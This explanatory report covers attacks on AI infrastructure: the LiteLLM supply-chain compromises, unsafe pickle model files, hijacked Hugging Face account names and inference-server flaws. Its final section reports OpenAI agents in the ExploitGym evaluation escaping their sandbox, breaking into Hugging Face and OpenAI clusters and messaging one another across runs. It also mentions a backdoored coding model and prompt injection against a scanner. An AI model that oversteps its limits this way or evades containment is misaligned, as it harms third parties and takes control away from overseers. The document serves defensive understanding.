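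A tag is a readable label, usually a version number, that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough control over a repository can point a tag at different code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers pointed Trivy's tags at the malicious release. A pipeline could therefore request the same version as the week before and receive the attackers' code.

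LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline. A scanner only needs to read code, but this one also had access to a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which PyPI's *Incident Report* traces to that exposed token.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cites evidence suggesting that the attackers bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source branch. NetSPI reported instead that the attackers hijacked a maintainer's GitHub account and misused the pipeline. The attackers may also have controlled that account, but a direct upload fits better with the clean source code and PyPI's explanation.

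In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the program that runs the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that runs whenever any Python program starts on the machine, even one that does not use LiteLLM. The malware searched for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords, the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to servers, and environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* also lists build pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to domains the attackers controlled, one of which had a name resembling LiteLLM's own.

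A mistake in the attackers' startup file helped to expose the malware, which could otherwise have run for longer before anyone noticed. The file launched another Python program, which ran the file again, and so on. According to Snyk, a developer named McMahon found his machine frozen for lack of memory, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

The malicious releases did not reach users of LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM builds it from a list that fixes the version of each package and so did not fetch them from PyPI. Developers who built their own images without fixing the version did not have this protection. Some people may also have installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because another package they used depended on it.

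### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI said it quarantined them, blocking access, 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI ran the registry and imposed the quarantine. The first user report also took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, which is longer than LiteLLM's estimate of the whole period.

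PyPI's download count also supports the longer period of 152 minutes. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version. There would be about 258,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch whatever version is newest.

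The number of victims is harder to establish because one automated system may download a package many times. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that on August 11 the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK based its estimate on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible, which is better evidence of harm than a download count.

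Even so, the estimate of 434,000 pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads. A company can download a package once and install that copy in many pipelines, which may explain part of the difference. The data may also include victims of other attacks in the Trivy campaign. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how many pipelines installed LiteLLM from PyPI.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

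### October: an agent's token opens the release pipeline

The October attack started with an experimental LiteLLM project that ran coding agents in the cloud to propose changes to code on GitHub. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file containing the project's master key in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) acknowledges that they never revoked the master key. Deleting a public file doesn't delete copies other people have made, and an intruder used the key on October 10, 136 days after the leak.

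Inside the agent system, the intruder found the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. This task needed only limited permissions, but the token came from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave an owner's access to every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed the second login step, so it did not ask for that step again before sensitive changes. The intruder took the token directly from the system that stored it, without having to deceive a model.

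The intruder then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect the secrets available there, including two engineers' tokens and credentials for several internal systems. The intruder searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The intruder first proposed a change that would make the pipeline take the package from a malicious repository, but could not get it approved. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and make the change.

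Normally, an authorized engineer had to start each release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The intruder used stolen tokens to do both.

The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on October 21. LiteLLM's staff learned of it about 80 minutes later. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the exposure periods as 11:39 to 13:23 UTC for the PyPI package and 11:46 to 14:20 for the container images. The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

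This time, users of the official image were at risk. Anyone who ran version 1.107.0 or a general tag such as "latest" during that period could get the malicious image. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

The new malware again ran whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it searched for many of the same secrets as in March, along with passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools. On cloud machines, it also requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* adds that the malware took the provider keys LiteLLM had stored. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way for the attacker to load more code onto the machine later.

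LiteLLM corrected its account of the attack during the investigation. It first believed that the intruder had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, and it did not know how the attack had begun. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) correctly reported the theft of GitHub tokens hours before LiteLLM published the final explanation. Jensen and Wang's version replaces the earlier ones and starts with the unrevoked master key.

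### Why the March repairs did not stop it

After the March attack, LiteLLM split its pipeline into isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* also describe a move to short-lived publishing credentials and a way for users to verify that a release "came from us". These were sensible responses to a scanner that had exposed a publishing token. A compromised scanner should no longer have access to a publishing token, and there should be no long-lived token to steal.

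The October intruder did not need a publishing token because an owner of the GitHub organization could change both the release instructions and the rules about who had to approve them. The isolated pipeline then carried out the new instructions.

On October 30, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why the earlier hardening failed. Jensen and Wang's account shows that the controls had little independence, although LiteLLM had at first written that the attacker needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token overrode the approval rules on the release repository. Jensen and Wang also concede that the token could have removed the requirement for the office device, so the attack was possible without relaxing that requirement, though relaxing it made the attack easier to hide.

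PyPI recommends that projects require a person to review each release on GitHub before publication. This helps when an attacker has stolen only one account, but the October intruder had several and could change the rules. A second approval would be independent of GitHub only if nobody could remove it with a GitHub token, for example because the package registry required it.

LiteLLM could have prevented this attack with less effort by revoking the master key in May. Cline made a similar mistake when it deleted the wrong publishing token. LiteLLM could also have given the agents their own GitHub account, with permission only to propose changes to the repositories they worked on. An intruder with that account's token would still have needed someone to accept a malicious change.

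LiteLLM temporarily removed every member but one from its GitHub organization, began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, and replaced the key it used to sign container images. In November, it opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before the public can study those fixes. This gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix is published, but it does not make the main release pipeline harder to take over.

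### What pins, signatures and provenance records prove

Developers can pin a dependency by specifying its exact version, so that an installation does not automatically take the newest one. A lock file does this for every package an application needs and stores a hash of each, which is a short value computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to a file produces a different hash, so if a downloaded file's hash matches the stored one, the file has not changed since the developer made the lock file.

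A malicious file can have a matching hash. StepSecurity found that the malicious startup file in version 1.82.8 had a valid hash in the package's own list of contents because the attackers had added both. A developer needs a hash recorded before the attack or obtained from a source the attackers do not control. The Trivy attack showed that version tags offer even less protection, so PyPI advises developers to identify workflow components by commit hash.

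Pinning also delays security fixes. LiteLLM fixed several serious flaws in 2026, including an SQL injection flaw in its API key check in April, and a company that never updates keeps such flaws. PyPI suggests a cooldown, a setting that refuses packages published within, for example, the past three days. In both attacks, PyPI blocked the malicious packages within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have avoided them. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which some update tools make automatically.

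After March, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing for PyPI, the method Cline now uses for npm. It replaces a stored token with a short-lived credential for a registered workflow. This establishes which workflow sent the release, but the registry does not inspect the build instructions the workflow ran.

A provenance record is a signed statement of where and how someone built software. PyPI publishes these records, which it calls attestations, for releases that use trusted publishing. A release that lacks its usual record deserves suspicion, as Cline's unauthorized release did. In March, LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so users could have learned little from a missing record. In October, a record could have accurately listed LiteLLM's genuine release workflow, because the intruder used it.

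A digital signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. LiteLLM began signing its container images after March. In October, its pipeline also signed the malicious release. The signature was valid and correctly identified LiteLLM's pipeline as the source, but the pipeline was running an intruder's instructions.

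In mid-November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so a thief can no longer copy one and use it elsewhere. Users now check that a particular workflow signed the image. In the check given in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* for December 4, this is the workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. But someone who could alter that repository and run its workflow, as the October intruder did, would presumably still obtain a signature that passes the check.

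Comparing a package with its public source code can reveal malicious code added during or after the build, but not code that an attacker has placed in the official source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, warns of the danger when the package and source do not match. LiteLLM made this comparison after March for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean. Programs compiled into machine code are harder to compare because two builds of the same source may differ.

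| Check | What a successful check establishes | March releases | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version pinned, with its hash | The file is the one the developer chose before | Keeps them out | Keeps it out |
| Trusted publishing | The registered workflow sent the release | Would have left no stored token to steal, if LiteLLM had disabled tokens | Gives no protection, because the intruder ran the workflow |
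| Image signature | The expected key or workflow signed the file | Does not apply, because the attackers uploaded only PyPI packages | Valid on malicious software |
| Comparison with official source | The package matches the published code | Reveals the added code | Should reveal that the package came from elsewhere |

Combining these checks gives a company the most protection. Pinning and a short delay keep the company from installing a new release before anyone has examined it. A signature or provenance record can expose a substitute that did not come from the usual pipeline. Somebody still has to inspect the code or its behavior to find out whether it is malicious.

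### Whether anyone altered prompts or answers

There is good evidence that both attacks exposed credentials. CloudSEK found stolen data from the March campaign. Martin reports that Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the October package and saw someone trying stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of its upload. The intruder was checking which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals often run models on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay, a practice called LLMjacking. When Martin wrote on October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

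No public evidence shows that anyone changed a prompt or a model's answer in either attack. The published analyses describe malware that looked for secrets. Jensen and Wang describe an intruder who searched LiteLLM's internal systems for more keys, especially keys to model providers. With a provider's key, a thief can send their own requests at the customer's expense, but the key alone does not let them change the answers the customer receives.

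The attackers had ways to do more. In version 1.82.7, their code ran inside the gateway server, which handles prompts and answers. In October, they could load further code onto infected machines. If they had copied or rewritten conversations on a gateway, its own logs might have contained no record of it, because code running there could have altered the logs too.

An accidental fault in July 2026 showed how easily such a change could go unnoticed. For six days, two versions of LiteLLM moved some instructions to a different place in requests from Claude Code to Amazon's model service. LiteLLM reported that the requests still succeeded and the answers were correct. But the change stopped Amazon's service from reusing much of its earlier processing, and daily spending doubled or tripled for affected customers' teams. An attacker who altered a few answers without raising the bill could be much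 harder to notice.

A company could look for such changes by comparing the prompts its programs sent with those the provider received, and the answers the provider sent with those the programs received. This works only if both the company and the provider kept records that the gateway could not edit.

LiteLLM told everyone who had run the October version on an internet-connected computer to replace every credential that the computer could reach. The Korean summary adds that users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling an earlier version. Rebuilding a gateway machine from a clean image is safer still, because any attacker code left running there could steal the new keys too.

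## Model files and shared inference servers

A company that uses a gateway such as LiteLLM can let providers run its models. If it runs a model itself, it has to download the model's files and install an inference server, and either can give an outsider control. Some model files run code as soon as a program opens them. Since 2024, researchers have also found serious flaws in inference servers and in the software that lets several customers share a machine's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations.

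### Why opening a model file can run code

Most AI developers work in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. Pickle can save almost any object in a program, including a complete model with its layers and settings. It saves the object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, an interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order.

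Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it, but some can import a function and call it with values from the file. A legitimate file might use these to turn stored bytes back into a table of weights, while a malicious file can use them to run operating system commands. The commands run with the permissions of the program that opened the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, note that people have publicized this danger since 2011. They also cite malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that could steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of a computer.

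Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format than pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only the weights and metadata such as the name and dimensions of each table of weights. The file has no way to call a function, so all the code comes from the program that loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that can run injected code, including joblib and HDF5.

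Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A model's repository can also contain Python code, which is as risky to run as any other downloaded program. The surrounding software can have flaws too. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reports one that let malicious models run code.

### How common pickle still is

*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

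Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. The difference between the two figures does not measure the change in pickle use, because the earlier study counted repositories of any age and the later one only new ones. New models probably use pickle less, but old ones remain in heavy use. In the earlier study, repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of them also offered a safetensors copy, since publishers often keep the pickle version after converting a model. A program may therefore load the unsafe copy even when a safe one is available.

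### What scanners and restricted loaders miss

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the results. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for potentially dangerous functions. This produces many false alarms because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' study "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 and found no malicious behaviour. In a separate test, PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files. Users who see warnings on a quarter of harmless files may start to ignore the warnings.

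Scanners also miss attacks. Three leading scanners could not process any of seven test files that an AI framework would have opened. One of the three also let through both examples of a new attack the researchers had devised. Microsoft's link filter failed against EchoLeak for a similar reason, because it interpreted an answer differently from the software that displayed it.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to reduce both kinds of error. It opens the file in the real framework, simulates the risky instructions without running them, and asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary loading. In a test on 1,051 files, it caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the rest. But the language model reads text from the suspect file, so an attacker could try to mislead it with a prompt injection.

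A restricted loader can call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model that this loader would block. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their models will load. PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, generates a separate list for each library from its source code. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

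A restricted loader is a stronger boundary than a scanner, because omitting a function from the loader's list usually just prevents a model from loading, while omitting one from the scanner's list can let an attack succeed. A company that can get its models in safetensors format should refuse pickle files altogether.

### When an abandoned account name changes hands

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's account name and the model's name. Unit 42 found in 2025 that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then publish a different model under the same two names, and every program that still used them would download it.

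Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company that publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. A competitor buys the company and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so clinics' software keeps working. The competitor then deletes the old account, a stranger registers its name and uploads a model, and the redirection stops. The clinics now receive the stranger's model without interruption. If the original company had deleted its account without moving the model, downloads would have failed until the stranger took over the name, and somebody might have investigated.

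Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which deploy models from Hugging Face, listed models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed. Google's platform still marked some of them as verified. The researchers registered one abandoned name from each platform's catalogue and uploaded a model containing remote-control code. When the platforms deployed the models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. Google's was a dedicated container with limited reach, while access to Microsoft's came with the permissions of the deployed service. The researchers removed the code after the demonstrations.

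Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models whose account names were available to register. After Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models without owners and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 said the underlying problem still affected anyone who fetched models by name alone.

This is a failure at the supply boundary, because an account name does not prove who owns the account today. Safetensors would have blocked the code in Unit 42's files, but a stranger could still have supplied weights that produced wrong answers. Unit 42 recommends requesting an exact version by its commit identifier, as PyPI advises for workflow components, or keeping a checked copy in storage the company controls. If a stranger takes over the name, a request for the old commit should fail instead of returning the stranger's model.

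### How a server answers requests and shares GPUs

An inference server keeps a model's weights in GPU memory while it answers requests. To use the GPU efficiently, it usually processes several users' requests together, calculating the next token for each until its answer is complete. It may also cache intermediate results to avoid repeating the work for a long prompt. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so servers spread them over several GPUs or machines that constantly exchange messages.

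GPUs are expensive, and one customer's model may leave them idle for much of the day. Cloud providers can therefore put several customers' containers on one machine, each with its own GPU or taking turns on the same one. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the containers to the GPUs. Whenever a container starts, part of the toolkit runs outside it with high privileges on the host machine.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this step, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container take full control of the host. An ordinary customer of a shared GPU service could have uploaded such a container, without having to find a machine exposed to the internet. From the host, that customer could have stolen or altered the data and models of everyone else on the machine.

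Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA announced it on July 15. It affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. It also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPUs in Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists the affected Operator versions as those up to 25.3.1, while the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists those up to 25.3.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of July 18, according to its assessment in that record.

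Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024. Its earlier research on AI services covered Hugging Face and Replicate, and the researchers had been able to reach customers' data on Replicate. Another toolkit flaw became public on July 1, 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. NVIDIA warned that this could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, although the attack is rated as difficult. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix.

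NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server that can run models from many frameworks. Its users include Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Dataconomy (2025). Triton passes each request to a component for that model's framework. The Python component uses shared memory to exchange data with a separate process that runs the model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that outsiders could access this memory, which was meant to be private. Someone without an account could have combined three flaws to take over the server, copy its models, read users' data and change the models' answers.

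SecurityWeek reported that two of the flaws were rated high severity and the third medium. The most serious scored 8.1, according to Security Affairs' *Chaining NVIDIA’s Triton Server flaws exposes AI systems to remote takeover*. These ratings understate the danger, because each covers a single flaw and an attacker could use all three together. NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07 on August 4, 2025. Wiz did not report any attacks.

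### One unsafe pattern in many servers

Many servers that spread a model over several machines use ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. In 2024, Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack accepted ZeroMQ messages without authentication and decoded them with pickle, so anyone who could connect to the server could run code on it. Oligo later found almost the same code in servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and the company Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source servers. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and the file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

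Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). SGLang's maintainers had only partly fixed the problem by then. Researchers have since found the pattern in other parts of SGLang and in two more projects.

| Software | Repaired or disclosed | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3, depending on the scorer | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
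| vLLM | May 2025 | Critical | Made a safer engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | 9.3 | Required messages to carry proof of a shared key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Critical | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | November 2025 | Critical | None when Oligo published |
| SGLang, two components | March 2026 | 9.8 | Version 0.5.10 |
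| SGLang, backup component | July 2026 | 9.1 | None at disclosure |
| LMDeploy | August 2026 | 9.3 | Version 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | October 2026 | 9.8 | None at disclosure |

Replacing pickle is a better fix than NVIDIA's check, which blocks senders who don't have the key. If the server still decodes messages with pickle, an attacker who breaks into one machine that holds the key could run code on the others.

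Several of these flaws affect only certain configurations. Orca Security, which found the March flaws in SGLang, says an attacker could exploit the two most serious only if the server exposed particular features to the network. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, advises projects to avoid pickle entirely. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) says SGLang's maintainers have started to replace it, but that the setting that allows pickle was still on by default in July. The score of 9.1 for that flaw comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a program that checks a message's type only after pickle has decoded the message, when any hostile code has already run.

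The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, which stores intermediate results for inference servers. The affected component accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but the article points out that the project's own Kubernetes example opens it to every network the machine is on. The component also runs with full administrative rights in the official container images. An engineer who follows the example could expose a server that the default settings would have protected.

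Removing pickle does not by itself make these internal connections safe. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026), published in November 2026, reported a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on a company's own computers. The flaw came from a memory error in an optional component that spreads work over several machines, and again an attacker did not need to log in. The developers fixed it in build b12658.

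### Evidence that attackers use these flaws

Most of the server flaws are known only from researchers' work. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, and some clearly belonged to inference servers in use. This finding does not show how many of the connections used pickle or how many attackers had tried them.

The clearest evidence of attackers' interest comes from a different flaw in LMDeploy, which could process images as well as text. When a user supplied an image's web address, the server acted as a confused deputy, fetching the image without checking whether the address belonged to the company's private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, running the vulnerable version. The attacker tried the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories.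 No exploit code was public, so the attacker probably worked from the warning itself.

In eight minutes, the attacker used the decoy to look for cloud credentials, databases and administrative services. A real server might have exposed credentials with access to stored models and training data. Sysdig recommends updating to version 0.12.3 or later, limiting the server's outbound traffic and using AWS's stricter metadata service. That service protects better here than it does against an AgentCore agent with a shell, because the image loader cannot make the special request the service requires.

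### What an intruder gains at each level

Someone who can replace only the weights in a safetensors file can change the model's answers. They cannot read prompts or reach other computers directly, because the weights do not run as a program. But if an agent uses the model, the altered output could lead to harmful tool calls.

An intruder inside the inference server can usually read prompts, copy weights and change answers. A company that runs a server for its own staff exposes only those staff, but a provider that sends many customers' requests to the same server could expose all those customers at once.

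An intruder who controls the host has this access to every container on the machine, including those running unrelated models, and may also obtain cloud credentials there. According to Sysdig, GPU machines that run models often have broad permissions, sometimes covering other cloud accounts, so the damage can spread beyond the customers who share the hardware.

### What a signed model can still do

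A publisher can sign a model's files the same way LiteLLM signs its container images. Checking the signature would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the weights in storage, unless the intruder could also sign the replacement.

Signing can also prevent the misuse of abandoned account names, but only if the company checks for the original publisher's key. If it accepts any signature from an account with the right name, a stranger who took over the name can sign a new model and pass the check. A strict check causes some inconvenience after an honest sale, since the new owner may use a different key. Developers often modify and republish each other's models, and any change to a file invalidates its original signature. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new version, and users have to decide whether to trust that person too.

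A correctly signed model may have been trained to misbehave. A dishonest publisher, or somebody who tampered with the training data, could produce a coding model that works normally until a prompt mentions a certain company and then writes insecure code. A pickle scanner would find nothing, and converting the file to safetensors would preserve the behaviour because it is in the weights. Testers might discover it by chance, but they cannot try every prompt. Companies therefore need to restrict what a signed model's output can do, for example by reviewing the code it writes and checking its tool calls.

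### What virtual machines isolate

Wiz concludes from its research that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as virtualization. Each customer's containers can run in a separate virtual machine, as agents do on AgentCore. A customer who exploited the NVIDIAScape flaw would then control only their own virtual machine and would need another flaw to reach anyone else's. This protection costs more if the provider gives each virtual machine a whole GPU that the customer does not fully use.

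Virtual machines do not protect a company from an intruder in its own inference server. They also do not separate data that customers keep in a shared service, as on AgentCore. In October 2026, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache let people read different customers' cached data without logging in. The maintainers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it. If it is true, running each customer's inference server in its own virtual machine would not prevent the leak, because the servers would still share a cache.

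## OpenAI and Anthropic: containing models under test and protecting model weights

A company that develops AI models has to confine them during tests and keep intruders from copying their weights. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to confine agents during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the environment in which it trains and tests models. Developers have published less about how they protect weights, and their commitments are meant to stop different kinds of attackers.

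### The isolation that was supposed to hold

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

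Each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network traffic. The agents had no direct internet access. They installed software packages from an internal service, so that their containers would not have to contact public registries.

The environment boundary was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and, in this evaluation, away from one another. Both protections depended on the package service, which many runs shared and which could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, got online, and used the service to leave one another messages. Stronger containers alone would not have prevented this, because the agents could contact the service without leaving their containers.

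The agents were trying to complete their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Some agents looked for solutions on Hugging Face, but breaking into another company did not improve their scores. Most of them already had the right answer by then but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

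### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers between July 10 and 13, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed. An agent loses little when an attempt fails, so it can try far more routes than a person would.

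Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models. Tampering could have spread the damage to companies that download them. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, tightened the checks on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

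The agents also attacked OpenAI. By July 19, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters and could reach cloud secrets there. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. As part of a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI later informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

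OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken it over. The company made repairs and restarted the evaluations on July 7, but agents were online again the next day. The responders had treated the July crash as a problem with one service, and the leaders in charge of the response did not know that agents in separate runs were working together.

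### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls surround each machine, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact. The change to these services is the most relevant to the July failure. Network rules for ordinary agents in a Kubernetes cluster have the same problem, because an agent can potentially escape through any service the rules permit.

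OpenAI also extended its monitoring, and automated systems now examine the written reasoning and actions of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

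The instructions and software that surround OpenAI's released models might also have helped. In later tests, they made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI could presumably keep an instruction to stay within the task even when it turns off the filters that would hide a model's hacking ability. But an evaluation can involve so many attempts that rare failures are still likely.

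### The September pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It described new network controls that should prevent any single compromise from giving a model internet access.

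On September 20, another agent got online from a training sandbox. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that a gap in the network filtering let the agent send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

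OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1, and said it would not resume training the model involved. (KSL's date for the incident, September 2, is probably missing a digit.) A single gap was enough to cause the incident, so either the August controls did not yet cover this sandbox or they did not work as planned.

### Offline training and a central halt

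OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the measures now in force. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job is supposed to stop automatically. The lack of access makes some training harder, because an agent cannot practise on the real web, but it also removes many legitimate connections that an agent could misuse.

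OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the containment to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes agents that, during these tests, escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between supposedly separate tasks. The results suggest that a new model may escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor, so testing once, before training starts, is not enough.

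A central system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it is built to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do, so in September such a system could have saved much of the two and a half hours only if somebody had given the order promptly. Halting a model does not recall data it has already sent or stop a program it has left running on another company's server.

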